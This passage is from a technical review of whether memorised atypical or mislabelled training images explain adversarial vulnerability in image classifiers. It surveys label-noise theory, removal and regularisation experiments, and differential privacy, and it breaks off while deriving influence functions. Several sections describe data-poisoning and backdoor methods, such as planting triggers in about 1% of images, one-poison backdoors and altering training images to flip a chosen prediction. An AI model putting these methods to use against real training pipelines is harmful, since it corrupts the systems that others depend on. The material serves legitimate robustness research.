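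In the plane of the data, only small areas around the mislabelled points were vulnerable. But almost all of each parallel plane belonged to a single class, so a shift of 0.04 in the third dimension could change the network's classification of nearly any point. The pattern appeared with three different random seeds. Almost total vulnerability occurred with only about five wrong labels, which is about as favourable to the memorisation hypothesis as a result could be.

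The experiment is very small, with one label in ten wrong, and the evidence consists of plots. The crossbars had also merged, so it is impossible to tell which mislabelled point a given attack exploited. The third dimension is almost unused, and Melamed and colleagues proved that networks can be steep in unused directions because of their random starting weights, regardless of the labels.

Paleka and Sanyal conjecture, but have not proved, that for a network with one hidden layer, the number of training images needed to guarantee vulnerability grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and dimensions. For a fixed noise rate, this would reduce the required number from an extremely large one to one closer to the size of real datasets.

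### Wrong labels on rare images

The harm also depends on which images have the wrong labels. Paleka and Sanyal's Proposition 6 uses a line with A common segments and B rare ones, where B is much larger than A. Half the data fall in the common segments and half in the rare ones, and the true label is the same everywhere. One training set has wrong labels at a rate of η throughout. The other has them only in the rare segments, at a rate of 2η, so both sets have the same expected number of wrong labels.

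When the training set's size is roughly proportional to A, every classifier that fits the evenly spread errors has an adversarial error of at least 1/8. If the errors are confined to rare segments, a classifier can fit them all with an adversarial error of only about A/B.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are A = 100 common segments and B = 100,000 rare ones, and that one wrong label makes its whole segment vulnerable. Each common segment holds 0.5% of the data, so one wrong label in each of the 100 puts half of all new data at risk. Each rare segment holds 0.0005%, so 100 wrong labels in rare segments put at most 0.05% at risk.

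This is hard to reconcile with the hypothesis that atypical images cause the vulnerability. In Feldman's worked example, a subpopulation that appears once among 50,000 training images has an expected frequency of 0.47/50,000. If 500 such images had wrong labels and each put only its own subpopulation at risk, about 0.5% of new images would be at risk.

Two explanations could resolve this difficulty. First, an image can be unlike the rest of its own class but close to many images of another, like the lobster that resembles crabs. The number of images it makes vulnerable then depends on how many images of the other class are nearby, which the memorisation score does not measure. Second, training might give rare images wide crossbars like those described above. Proposition 6 does not rule this out, because it shows only that a robust classifier exists, and training may not find it.

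The location of errors may also matter for real networks. Paleka and Sanyal use it to explain why human label errors did less harm than random ones at the same rate in their experiments, and why a CIFAR-10 network that fit thousands of human errors was almost as robust as one trained on the original labels.

Another possible explanation is that people tend to confuse similar classes, such as cats and dogs, whereas a random error may label a cat as a lorry. Fitting a cat labelled "dog" might only require bending a boundary that already passes nearby. The experiment matched the rate of errors but not the pairs of classes involved, so it does not distinguish between the two explanations. Moving the human errors to randomly chosen images while keeping the same confusions between classes could do so.

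### Chosen errors and random ones

An adversary who can choose where the errors go should need fewer of them. Paleka and Sanyal compare a poisoner, who inserts N mislabelled images anywhere in the data distribution, with random label flips at a rate of η. They count a test image as vulnerable if a mislabelled training image lies within the budget. Let P be the share of images that the best possible poisoner makes vulnerable at a budget of ρ. Random flips make at least P/2 vulnerable at a budget of 2ρ, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the training set has

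T ≥ (2N / (ηP)) × ln(N / δ)

images. The proof places a ball around each of the poisoner's images and discards the sparse balls, as before. Random errors eventually land in all the others. The logarithm reflects the extra draws it takes to hit the last few, and the budget doubles because a random error can land on the far side of a ball.

Paleka and Sanyal conclude that random label noise is almost as harmful as poisoning. That is true of how the two scale, but the constants matter when the question is how few bad images are enough. Suppose a poisoner inserts 500 bad images into a training set of 50,000 and makes half of all test images vulnerable. For random noise at a rate of 1%, the theorem requires about 1.8 million training images, some 18,400 of them mislabelled, to give a guarantee with 95% confidence. That is 37 times as many wrong labels, and the guarantee covers only a quarter of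 test images, with twice the perturbation budget. Random noise might do more damage in practice, since the theorem only guarantees a minimum.

The comparison also limits what a poisoner can achieve just by choosing where the bad images lie. The 500 chosen images can only endanger test images within the perturbation budget of one of them. Real photographs are much further apart than a budget of 8/255, so on this measure even a perfect poisoner would endanger almost no CIFAR-10 test images. A few images can matter only if training carries their effects much further than the budget.

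### Altering a single training image

Koh and Liang (2017) showed in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* that altering training images can change how a classifier labels a different image. They trained an Inception v3 network to tell dogs from fish, using 900 images of each, and it classified 591 of 600 test images correctly. For each of those 591 images, they looked for a tiny alteration to the training images that would make the network get the test image wrong. They chose the direction of each alteration using influence functions, which estimate how a training image affects a prediction, and retrained the network after every step. The alterations were so small that the images still rounded to the same pixel values from 0 to 255.

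For 335 of the test images (57%), altering one of the 1,800 training images was enough to change the classifier's prediction. Altering two was enough for 77%, and altering ten was enough for all but one.

Koh and Liang attacked each test image separately, with a different altered training set each time, so these figures do not mean that one training image controlled 57% of the test set. They also attacked 30 photographs of a single dog together, and one altered training image changed the network's answer for 16 of them.

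Ambiguous and mislabelled training images were especially effective, which favours the memorisation hypothesis. The network had low confidence in their labels, so they had a large influence on it. The image used against the 30 photographs showed both a dog and a fish, and the network's confidence in its label was 77%, the lowest in the training set.

Koh and Liang trained only the network's top layer and kept the others fixed after earlier training on ImageNet, so in effect they fitted a linear classifier to features from that earlier training. Paleka and Sanyal note that a few wrong labels can badly damage linear classifiers, while the ordinary accuracy of neural networks is surprisingly hard to lower by flipping a small share of labels.

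The frozen layers also explain how such small alterations could work. The altered images moved by less than 1% of the average distance between a training image and the centre of its class when measured in pixel values, but by about that average distance when measured in the features passed to the top layer. The frozen layers were thus highly sensitive to imperceptible changes before anyone altered a training image. This sensitivity is the adversarial vulnerability that the memorisation hypothesis is meant to explain, and here it came from the earlier training on ImageNet.

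Koh and Liang's test images were also unaltered. Their experiment shows that one training image can determine how a classifier labels an ordinary photograph. It does not show that the training image makes photographs easy to attack. They expected attacks through training images to become harder with more training data.

### Planted triggers

Backdoor attacks more closely match the single-set version. An attacker adds the same mark, called a trigger, to some of the training images and gives them all the same label. The network learns to associate the mark with that label. It still classifies ordinary images well, but tends to give the attacker's label to any image with the mark.

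Altering a very small share of the training images can make a network misclassify most test images on demand. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) gives 1% as a typical figure, which would be 500 images in CIFAR-10, and cites work in which about 100 images were enough for datasets collected from the web.

A small group of poisoned images can also make a classifier vulnerable to triggers that the attacker never planned. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found several such triggers without using the original trigger or the training data.

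In theory, one planted example can be enough to make a classifier vulnerable. Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) prove this for linear classifiers and a class of neural networks in *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*. The planted point lies in a random direction, which in a space of many dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all the ordinary data. The rest of the training set therefore does little to counteract what the model learns from that point. If the ordinary data do not vary at all in that direction, the planted point does not change a linear model's predictions on ordinary data.

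The theorem for linear classifiers requires the planted point to be longer than n × τ × R, where n is the number of training examples, R is the length of the longest ordinary example and τ limits how closely the planted direction may align with any of them. For 50,000 examples in 3,072 dimensions, τ has to be about 0.09 to be fairly safe. The planted point would then be more than 4,000 times as long as the longest ordinary image, which is impossible for a picture with pixel values between 0 and 255. Peinemann and colleagues report that much smaller points worked in their experiments on real datasets. Even so, the proof concerns a point that an attacker has designed to dominate training, unlike a stray photograph of a half-hidden lobster.

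Peinemann and colleagues also describe an earlier result that, under certain conditions, a classifier can acquire a backdoor only if it has spare capacity to memorise, meaning that it can learn more than its ordinary task requires. Networks that can fit random labels have plenty of this capacity. The result does not show that ordinary training uses it in the same way.

Planted images are coordinated in a way that natural mistakes usually aren't. Khaddaj and colleagues measure a feature's strength by how much the network's output on images with that feature changes when one more training image contains it. Five hundred images with the same red square and the same label all strengthen one feature, whereas as many unrelated labelling errors each push the network in a different direction and leave an attacker no single mark to exploit.

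Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022) report in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation* that the targets of attacks that use planted images depend on an abnormal number of highly influential training examples, while other test inputs tend to have many weak influences and few strong ones.

A trigger doesn't have to be small, either. It can be a visible sticker or a pattern across the whole picture, far outside the perturbation budgets used for adversarial examples. Networks are easy to attack within those budgets even when nobody has planted images in their training data. Planting images adds another cause of failure, so we cannot infer from a successful attack what made the network vulnerable before.

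### Triggers that nobody planted

Ordinary datasets also contain similar triggers by accident, which makes the evidence from planted images more important. Khaddaj and colleagues show that adding a small tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier label it "tennis ball". They also cite work in which adding antlers to images made CIFAR-10 classifiers more likely to predict "deer". *Natural Backdoor Datasets* (2022) reports that existing large image datasets contain subsets in which everyday objects can serve as triggers. *EX-RAY* (2021) reports that up to 40% of 552 clean models in a competition to detect planted backdoors had natural backdoors that were hard to tell from planted ones.

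The largest of these surveys, *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (Tao, Wang and colleagues, 2022), examined 56 normally trained models, 40 of them image classifiers. It found 315 natural backdoors, with at least one in every model. On one ImageNet network, a patch covering 0.9% of the picture produced the chosen wrong answer for about 94% of the validation images. Not every kind of planted trigger had a natural counterpart. Triggers that slightly warp the picture worked on only about 32% of images on average across 20 CIFAR-10 networks.

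The known examples suggest that such triggers come from features shared by many training images, though a few odd images could in principle produce one. ImageNet has about 1,300 training images per class, and those in the "tennis ball" class have a tennis ball in common. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 images of deer. *EX-RAY* gives the example of two similar birds, a hummingbird and a junco, where pasting one bird's beak onto the other may change the classifier's answer even if no training image is mislabelled or unusual.

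To test the role of the dataset, Tao and colleagues built triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks and tried them on networks with different designs. Most of the triggers still worked more than 70% of the time. They conclude that the composition of the dataset is the main cause, and suspect that the networks all pick up the same low-level patterns. But the networks had the same training images, so the triggers may have worked because the networks had memorised a few of the same ones. Training the networks on separate halves of the data would have been a better test.

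Fine-pruning is meant to remove planted backdoors by deleting units that ordinary images rarely activate. Tao and colleagues found that it hardly affected natural backdoors. They explain that a planted trigger adds abnormal behaviour to a network, whereas a natural trigger relies on features that the network also uses for ordinary images. This explanation is closer to Ilyas and colleagues' account of adversarial examples than to the memorisation hypothesis.

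A few images could conceivably create a natural backdoor. Khaddaj and colleagues pasted hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels, and the network became more likely to classify an image as a cat if it contained a hat. If a rare object happened to occur in only a handful of training images, all of one class, a network might learn the same kind of association. However, adding a hat is a large and visible change, unlike a small perturbation. Tao and colleagues note that making networks more robust to small perturbations does little to remove backdoors, which suggests that backdoors and vulnerability to small perturbations have at least partly different causes.

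## What happens when the suspect images are removed or left unlearned

Experiments with planted images do not show how much harm the images already in an ordinary dataset do. Removing the suspect images, retraining the network and attacking it again tests this directly. Researchers have mostly run such tests with adversarial training, but the memorisation hypothesis concerns the vulnerability that standard training produces, and memorised images may not matter equally in both.

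### Would clean labels be enough?

Sanyal and colleagues state that removing noisy labels is not enough to make a classifier robust, but they rely mainly on cases that never had wrong labels. One is their theorem about clusters on a grid. In a related experiment, they trained three networks on coloured blobs in a plane and compared them with a nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the colour of the closest training point. All three networks learned boundaries that were simpler than the rule's and left smaller margins around the blobs.

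Their evidence from photographs comes from CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 broader groups. They trained one ResNet-50 on the groups and another on the 100 classes, then added up the second network's class scores within each group. The network trained on the finer labels had a lower adversarial error at every perturbation budget they tried. Yet the finer labels contain at least as many mistakes, because any image in the wrong group is also in the wrong class, and other images may be in the wrong class within the right group. Smaller classes probably also contain more exceptions for a network to memorise. Robustness improved without any obvious reduction in memorisation.

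These results show that clean labels would not guarantee robustness, but they do not measure how much robustness a classifier would gain from deleting the wrong labels in a real dataset.

### What adversarial training leaves unfitted

Adversarially trained networks are far more robust than others, but they fail to fit some of their training images. To see which ones, Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST. Standard training fitted every label. Adversarial training, with changes of up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, left 997 training images misclassified, and 994 of those had randomised labels. A random sample of 997 images would include only about 150 with randomised labels.

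The number of wrong labels that the network did fit supports the memorisation hypothesis less well. Fifteen per cent of the 60,000 images, or 9,000, were given random labels, and about 900 of those would have received their true label by chance. Of the remaining 8,100 or so wrong labels, the adversarially trained network fitted roughly 7,100, leaving only one in eight unfitted. In the earlier worked case with ten balls, leaving that proportion of mislabelled images unfitted would still make 99% of test images vulnerable. So if this network withstood attacks well, it did so even though it had memorised most of the wrong labels.

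Sanyal and colleagues also worked with the unaltered datasets, inspecting by hand the training images that adversarially trained networks got wrong. Some of these images were mislabelled, and standard training had fitted them. The search covered only images that adversarial training had got wrong, so it does not show whether adversarial training leaves most label errors unfitted.

Most of the unfitted images in CIFAR-10 probably have correct labels. The accuracies that Sanyal and colleagues give for ResNet-50 networks on unattacked images allow a rough count:

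| Training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Unfitted training images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.98% | 95.25% | about 10 |
| Adversarial, changes of length 0.25 | 97.23% | 92.77% | about 1,400 |
| Adversarial, changes of length 1.0 | 86.03% | 81.62% | about 7,000 |

Even at the smaller budget, the unfitted images far outnumber the 270 or so training labels that are probably wrong. The unfitted images also tend to have high memorisation scores, so many of them are probably atypical.

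Adversarial training seems to lose some test accuracy because it leaves atypical images unfitted. For each test image that an adversarially trained network got wrong, Sanyal and colleagues searched the ten most influential unfitted training images for one that looked similar. They found nearly identical pairs, and a network with standard training classified both images in each pair correctly, as Feldman's argument predicts.

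None of this shows that leaving images unfitted makes a network robust, since attacked versions of unusual images may just be harder to learn. For example, if an image of a plate looks like an apple, the network can hardly classify every slightly altered version of it correctly without getting some apples wrong.

Adversarial training does not rule out memorisation. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and adversarially trained a large network against pixel changes of up to 8/255. Training failed to converge with the usual method. They also tried TRADES, a variant that combines the ordinary loss on unaltered images with a penalty when an attack changes the network's output. With TRADES, the network reached nearly 100% accuracy on its training images, even under a 10-step PGD attack.

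This result also supports the earlier point that photographs are too far apart for an attacker to move one onto another. If two training images with different labels differed by less than 16/255 at every pixel, the regions that an attacker can reach from each would overlap, and no network could classify every point in both regions correctly. Since the network fitted random labels almost perfectly under attack, such close pairs must be rare in CIFAR-10.

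### Robust accuracy falls as memorisation begins

Better evidence that memorisation does harm comes from the later stages of adversarial training. Training programs usually cut the learning rate sharply partway through. Shortly after the first cut, robust accuracy starts to fall on test images while it keeps rising on training images. Rice, Wong and Kolter identified this pattern, known as robust overfitting, in 2020.

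Dong and colleagues measured how robust accuracy changed during training on CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-18 and a perturbation budget of 8/255. They tested the model with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and is harder to withstand than PGD alone. Robust accuracy fell from a peak of 47.74% to 41.84% at the end of training, while ordinary test accuracy rose slightly, from 83.75% to 84.82%. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, robust accuracy fell by more than eight points.

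Dong and colleagues attribute this to the network memorising labels that are too confident. A training label normally assigns 100% to one class, but some pictures lie close to a decision boundary, and an attacked version of such a picture may hardly warrant that certainty. They call these labels noisy, by which they do not mean errors in the dataset. In support, they found no robust overfitting at small perturbation budgets, where attacked pictures stay close to the originals. Two networks trained from different random starting values also largely agreed on which images were hard to fit, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

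Dong and colleagues then compared several ways of limiting memorisation. Co-teaching trains two networks together, and each selects images whose labels look reliable for the other to train on, which excludes the suspect images. Label smoothing moves a little of the target probability from the labelled class to the others. Temporal ensembling keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each image and penalises departures from it, which discourages a late jump to full confidence. The table gives robust accuracy under AutoAttack.

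| Method | Best during training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 47.74% | 41.84% |
| With label smoothing | 49.02% | 44.39% |
| With co-teaching | 49.60% | 48.49% |
| With temporal ensembling | 50.59% | 49.62% |

Dropping suspect images made the network 6.65 points more robust at the end of training. Stopping training at the best point gave most of that gain without dropping any images, and dropping them was only 1.86 points better than early stopping. Temporal ensembling did better than dropping images and kept all of them. The harm therefore seems to come more from fitting these images' labels with full confidence than from having the images in the training set.

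These results support the contributory version of the hypothesis. Fitting difficult images late in training reduces robustness somewhat, and preventing it restores most of what was lost. But even with the best of these methods, about half the test images remained vulnerable. Early stopping here means ending adversarial training early, so the results do not show that stopping standard training early would produce a robust network. Shamir and colleagues found that a standard network's decision boundary had already moved close to the images after a few passes through the data.

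### Dropping the atypical images

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2021) ran a more direct experiment in *Towards the Memorization Effect of Neural Networks in Adversarial Training*, removing CIFAR-100 training images according to their published memorisation scores. They counted a training image as atypical if it scored above 0.15, as about 40% do, and as typical if it scored below 0.02. They ran adversarial training on all the typical images plus none, a fifth or all of the atypical ones. They tested the networks on typical test images, which standard networks usually classify correctly and which do not depend strongly on any atypical training image.

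A ResNet-18 did worse on typical test images when its training set included more atypical images. When trained with all the atypical images, it classified 85% of the typical test images correctly, and 44% under a PGD attack at 8/255. When trained without any, it classified 92% correctly, and 52% under the same attack.

Removal has a real effect, in the direction that the memorisation hypothesis predicts. The result still falls well short of the single-set version, because the eight-point gain came from deleting forty per cent of CIFAR-100, about 20,000 images, which is not a small set. The gain also applies only to typical test images. A network that has never seen a rare kind of plate will usually fail on such plates whether or not anyone attacks it.

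Xu and colleagues blame the images that resemble another class. One of their examples is a plate that looks very much like an apple. A network that learns to call it a plate will have trouble recognising apples. Xu and colleagues describe CIFAR-100 as having few or no wrong labels, but Northcutt and colleagues' check of its test set suggests otherwise. Many mislabelled images would have high memorisation scores, so the experiment probably removed them along with the atypical images and cannot separate the two effects.

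Both networks in this comparison were trained to the end, after robust overfitting had set in. In a separate comparison, Xu and colleagues kept all the images and stopped adversarial training when robust accuracy was highest. Robust accuracy on typical test images was 59.0%, compared with 51.0% at the point of highest ordinary accuracy, which came late in training. Stopping early thus improved robust accuracy on these images at least as much as deleting 20,000 others did. Even with the atypical images removed from training, robust accuracy on typical ones declined slightly late in training, so atypical images are not the only cause of robust overfitting.

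Xu and colleagues also tried to suppress only the harmful images. Their method, benign adversarial training, gives each atypical image that the network currently gets wrong the weight

w = exp(−α q)

where q is the highest probability that the network assigns to any wrong class, and α controls the strength of the effect. With α = 2, an atypical plate that the network takes for an apple with 80% confidence counts for about a fifth of an ordinary image. A second component of the method keeps the network's representations of typical images from different classes apart.

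The results on CIFAR-100, again under PGD at 8/255, were:

| Method | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy | Robust accuracy, typical test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, most robust point | 56.9% | 27.4% | 59.0% |
| Adversarial training, most accurate point | 57.8% | 21.9% | 51.0% |
| Benign adversarial training, α = 1 | 59.5% | 27.3% | 58.8% |
| Benign adversarial training, α = 2 | 59.3% | 27.4% | 60.3% |

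Giving the suspect images less weight prevented robust overfitting and raised ordinary accuracy, but overall robust accuracy was no higher than with early stopping. If these images caused most of the remaining vulnerability, reducing their weight should have raised robust accuracy above that level.

Xu and colleagues report that, under standard training, memorising atypical images did not lower performance on typical images or make the representations of different classes more alike. The memorisation hypothesis is about standard training, so this looks like strong evidence against blaming atypical images. The evidence is weaker if it rests on attacks at 8/255, because standard networks have almost no robust accuracy to lose at that perturbation size.

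### Dropping the most difficult images

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, selected images by difficulty, measured by how often a network misclassifies an image during training. Difficulty differs from the memorisation score, but the two seem to pick out similar images. Under attack, an adversarially trained network could reach up to 100% accuracy on the 5,000 most difficult CIFAR-10 images if its training included them, but only about zero if it didn't. A network trained without the 5,000 easiest images still classified many of them correctly under attack.

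Removing the 10,000 hardest images, a fifth of the dataset, raised robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255 from 51.80% to 53.36% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images instead lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. The gains shrank when more than a fifth of the images were removed. Lee and colleagues used adaptive auto attack, a strong attack that adjusts its starting points and concentrates on the images it is most likely to break, so the gain of about 1.5 points is unlikely to be an artefact of a weak attack. The gain is still very small compared with that from adversarial training itself, which raises robust accuracy at this budget from almost zero to about 50%.

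In a broader comparison, Lee and colleagues trained on all the images for 90 passes, then continued without the most difficult 10%. They also tested keeping every image but softening its label in proportion to the image's difficulty. The table gives robust accuracy under adaptive auto attack. STL-10 is another set of photographs in ten classes.

| Dataset and budget | Adversarial training | Most difficult 10% removed | Labels softened by difficulty |
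|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 51.80% | 52.56% | 54.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 4/255 | 71.96% | 72.64% | 74.01% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.04% | 82.70% | 84.51% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 27.36% | 28.05% | 29.33% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 35.20% | 40.87% | 42.01% |
| STL-10, 8/255 | 33.12% | 33.15% | 34.75% |

Removing the images changed robust accuracy by less than a point on every dataset except SVHN. Softening the labels worked better than removal in every row, as temporal ensembling did for Dong and colleagues. This again suggests that the harm comes from fitting difficult images too confidently. But the network had already trained on these images for 90 passes, so the comparison tests only the effect of memorising them late in training.

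The choice of attack also made a large difference to the SVHN results. Under plain PGD, softening the labels seemed to raise robust accuracy from 52.88% to 76.53%, a gain of nearly 24 points, but under adaptive auto attack the gain was less than seven points.

Removing difficult images stopped helping at the smallest perturbation budget. Adversarial training with a budget of zero is standard training, so the trend gives some reason to doubt that these images do much harm in standard training. But each network in the comparison was tested against attacks at the budget used in its training, so the trend is not evidence of how removal would affect a standard network under a small attack.

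Lee and colleagues also tested whether these images need correct labels, as opposed to merely being in the training set. They randomised the labels of the 5,000 most difficult CIFAR-10 images, a tenth of the dataset, and repeated adversarial training. Robust accuracy stayed close to its level with the original labels. When they randomised the labels of the 5,000 easiest images instead, robust accuracy fell throughout training. This fits Paleka and Sanyal's argument that a wrong label does more damage among many similar images than on an isolated one. The result also means that thousands of wrong labels can do very little extra harm if they are on images that the network could fit only by memorising.

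The difficult images do have a good deal in common with the rest of the dataset. A network from standard training on only the 10,000 most difficult classified 77.60% of test images correctly, almost as many as one trained on the 10,000 easiest (78.46%). Under adversarial training, the difference was enormous:

| Training images | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 easiest | 61.63% | 39.56% |
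| 10,000 most difficult | 19.92% | 8.68% |

A network can learn to classify ordinary photographs from the difficult images, so these images evidently contain useful non-robust features. Lee and colleagues build a mathematical model on this idea, in which a difficult image has no robust features, only non-robust ones and a feature that helps with that image during training but is unreliable on new images. They prove that adding such images to adversarial training lowers robust accuracy. This result follows largely from their assumption about difficult images, but the experiments give that assumption some support.

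Removal experiments are hard to interpret. If deleting difficult images makes a network more robust, the reason could be that it has fewer exceptions to memorise, or that it trains on fewer images in which only non-robust features predict the label. The second explanation would support the rival account, which attributes adversarial vulnerability to non-robust features.

### Penalising memorisation in standard training

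Another approach keeps all the images but discourages the network from memorising them. Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026), in *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each training image a second, random label unrelated to its content. They attach a small extra layer to the network and train that layer to predict the random labels from the network's internal activations. The layer can succeed only if the activations identify individual images. On a vision transformer trained on ImageNet in the standard way, it predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, although there were 100,000 possible labels.

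Becker and colleagues then add a penalty to the rest of the network's loss whenever the extra layer succeeds:

L_reg = λ log(1 − p)

where p is the probability that the extra layer assigns to the image's random label and λ sets the strength. The logarithm falls towards minus infinity as p approaches 1, so for this term they reverse the usual sign convention and train the network to raise it. The extra layer keeps trying to identify images, while the network learns activations that make this difficult.

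At the best setting, ordinary test accuracy rose by 1.5 points to 68.5%. As a control, Becker and colleagues reshuffled the random labels after every pass through the data, so that nothing remained to be memorised, and the gain disappeared. They also attacked the networks at 1/255, a budget small enough to leave standard networks some robust accuracy:

| Attack | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
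| One-step gradient attack | 23.4% | 24.9% |
| PGD | 16.6% | 18.0% |
| APGD-T, a targeted attack with adaptive steps | 17.6% | 18.5% |
| Random noise, no attacker | 25.1% | 26.2% |

Every figure improved, but by no more than ordinary accuracy did. Among the images that each network classifies correctly without an attack, the share still classified correctly under PGD rose from about 25% to 26%. Robustness to random noise improved by a similar amount, so the penalty gave no particular protection against deliberate attacks. The attacks ran at default settings, and APGD-T, normally the stronger method, did less damage than PGD, so true robust accuracy may be lower in both columns.

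This experiment comes closer to the memorisation hypothesis than the others discussed so far, because it uses standard training, real photographs and a small perturbation budget. Memorisation fell a great deal, yet more than four-fifths of test images remained vulnerable to changes of a single step per pixel. To check whether the memorisation had really gone, Becker and colleagues froze a network trained with the penalty and trained an extra layer on it, which recovered under 15% of the random labels.

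A defender of the hypothesis can reply that the penalty targets something other than memorisation. On CIFAR-100, the extra layer's success on an image was almost uncorrelated with the image's memorisation score (0.08). The layer measures only whether the activations identify the image, and a network can retain that information even about a typical picture of a dog. There is some connection, since the penalty reduced the fitting of wrong labels when Becker and colleagues added 10% label noise to ImageNet. Attacking the networks trained on noisy labels would have been a better test, but they published no such attacks alongside the results above.

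The penalty also moved some memorisation to earlier blocks. When the extra layer was attached after the last of the transformer's 12 blocks, random labels became harder to predict from that block but easier to predict from blocks 2 to 6. The network may have continued to use image-specific information at this earlier stage, where the penalty did not detect it. Penalising all 12 blocks prevented the shift but did not improve ordinary accuracy.

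### Removing memorised images exposes others

Deleting images has a similar problem, because it can turn images that were safe into exceptions. Carlini, Papernot and colleagues (2022) showed this in *The Privacy Onion Effect* using membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a given image was in a network's training set. The attack works best on images that the network treats very differently after training on them, which are mostly atypical or mislabelled.

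Carlini and colleagues trained 200,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10 and measured how often the privacy attack succeeded on each image. They then removed the 5,000 most exposed images, trained new networks on random halves of the remaining 45,000 and attacked again. They compared the two attacks at a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000. The first attack identified 1.5% of all the training images but only 0.1% of the 45,000 that stayed, so removing the other 5,000 should have cut the attack's success to a fifteenth. But after retraining, the attack identified 0.6% of the remaining images.

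Several simpler explanations do not account for the effect. The scores were stable, with a correlation of 0.9998 between two independent sets of 100,000 networks. Removing 5,000 random images, or the 5,000 least exposed, barely affected the attack, so the smaller training set was not responsible. The effect also persisted after the researchers deleted duplicates.

Carlini and colleagues replaced the 5,000 most exposed images with 5,000 randomly labelled pictures from CIFAR-100, which gave the networks just as much to memorise. Previously safe CIFAR-10 images still became exposed, so the networks were not simply using freed capacity to memorise something else. The most likely explanation is that whether an image is an outlier depends on the other images in the dataset. If a dataset contains two photographs of a rare bird and one is removed, the other becomes the only example of its kind.

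Membership inference does not measure adversarial vulnerability, so these results do not show that the newly memorised images make a network easier to attack, as the deleted ones may have done. They do mean that if a network is as easy to attack after the deletion as before, memorisation may still be the cause, because the network has memorised new images. Removing images in several smaller rounds did not solve this problem, as the privacy results were much the same.

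Memorisation may still make a network vulnerable to adversarial attack if, once the memorised exceptions are removed, the network memorises new ones that do the same harm. In that case, deleting one small set of images cannot make the network much more robust.

### Limiting the influence of every image

Carlini and colleagues conclude that preventing memorisation probably requires a guarantee that covers all images at once. Differential privacy provides one. A training method has this property with parameter ε if, for any two training sets S and S′ that differ by one image, and for any set O of possible trained networks,

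P[network from S is in O] ≤ e^ε × P[network from S′ is in O]

A small ε means that adding or removing one image can hardly change the outcome. In practice, the definition usually also allows a small probability of failure, which the following calculation leaves out.

The guarantee sets an upper limit on the memorisation score. Let p be the probability that a network classifies an image correctly after training with it, and q the probability after training without it. Applying the definition to correct answers gives p ≤ e^ε q. Applying it to wrong answers, with the two training sets exchanged, gives 1 − q ≤ e^ε (1 − p). Adding the two inequalities and writing m for the score p − q gives 1 + m ≤ e^ε (1 − m), so

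m ≤ (e^ε − 1) / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 0.1, no image can have a memorisation score above 0.05. The limit rises to 0.46 at ε = 1 and to 0.999 at ε = 8, which allows almost any score.

The same limit applies to adversarial vulnerability. Let O be the set of networks that an attacker can fool on a particular test photograph within a given perturbation budget. At ε = 0.1, no single training image can change the probability that the photograph is vulnerable by more than five percentage points. If standard networks are fragile because each attack depends on one memorised image, networks with this guarantee should be much more robust.

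The guarantee is weaker for groups of images, because removing k images multiplies ε by k. At ε = 0.1, removing five images could change the probability by up to 24 percentage points, and for a hundred images there is effectively no limit. Differential privacy at this level would therefore test the per-attack version of the hypothesis fairly well if each attack depends on one or two images. It would test the single-set version much less well, since a few hundred mislabelled images together could still make a network fragile.

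Strong privacy guarantees usually lower accuracy, as Feldman's theory predicts, and this complicates the test further. Gilmer and colleagues' work on spheres shows that a less accurate classifier can have errors closer to typical inputs for purely geometric reasons. If a private network were as easy to attack as a standard one, its extra errors might have offset any robustness it gained by memorising less. A fairer test would compare it with a non-private network of the same accuracy.

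## How to search for the training images behind an attack

Researchers running removal experiments have mostly chosen images for being atypical, difficult or mislabelled. An image can be all three without making a network easier to attack, so a better test would choose images by their estimated effect on attacks.

Trying every possible set of images is infeasible because there are about 10^170 ways to choose 50 images from the 50,000 in CIFAR-10, and each choice would require training a new network. Even removing images one at a time would take too many training runs. Researchers therefore use data attribution, which estimates how a model's behaviour depends on its training examples without a separate training run for each one.

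### Influence functions

The best-known method is the influence function, which Koh and Liang used to decide how to alter their training images. It estimates the effect of removing an image by extrapolating from the effect of a tiny change in that image's weight.

Suppose training has found the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss over n images. Now add a small extra weight ε to the loss on one training image z. At the new minimum θ̂(ε), the gradient with respect to the parameters is again zero:

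(1/n) Σ ∇L(zᵢ, θ̂(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ̂(ε)) = 0

Differentiating with respect to ε and setting ε to 0 gives

H · dθ̂/dε + ∇L(z, θ̂) = 0, so dθ̂/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. The image z already has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/n. By the chain rule, the loss on a test image then changes by about

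(1/n) ∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive result means the network would do worse on the test image without z.

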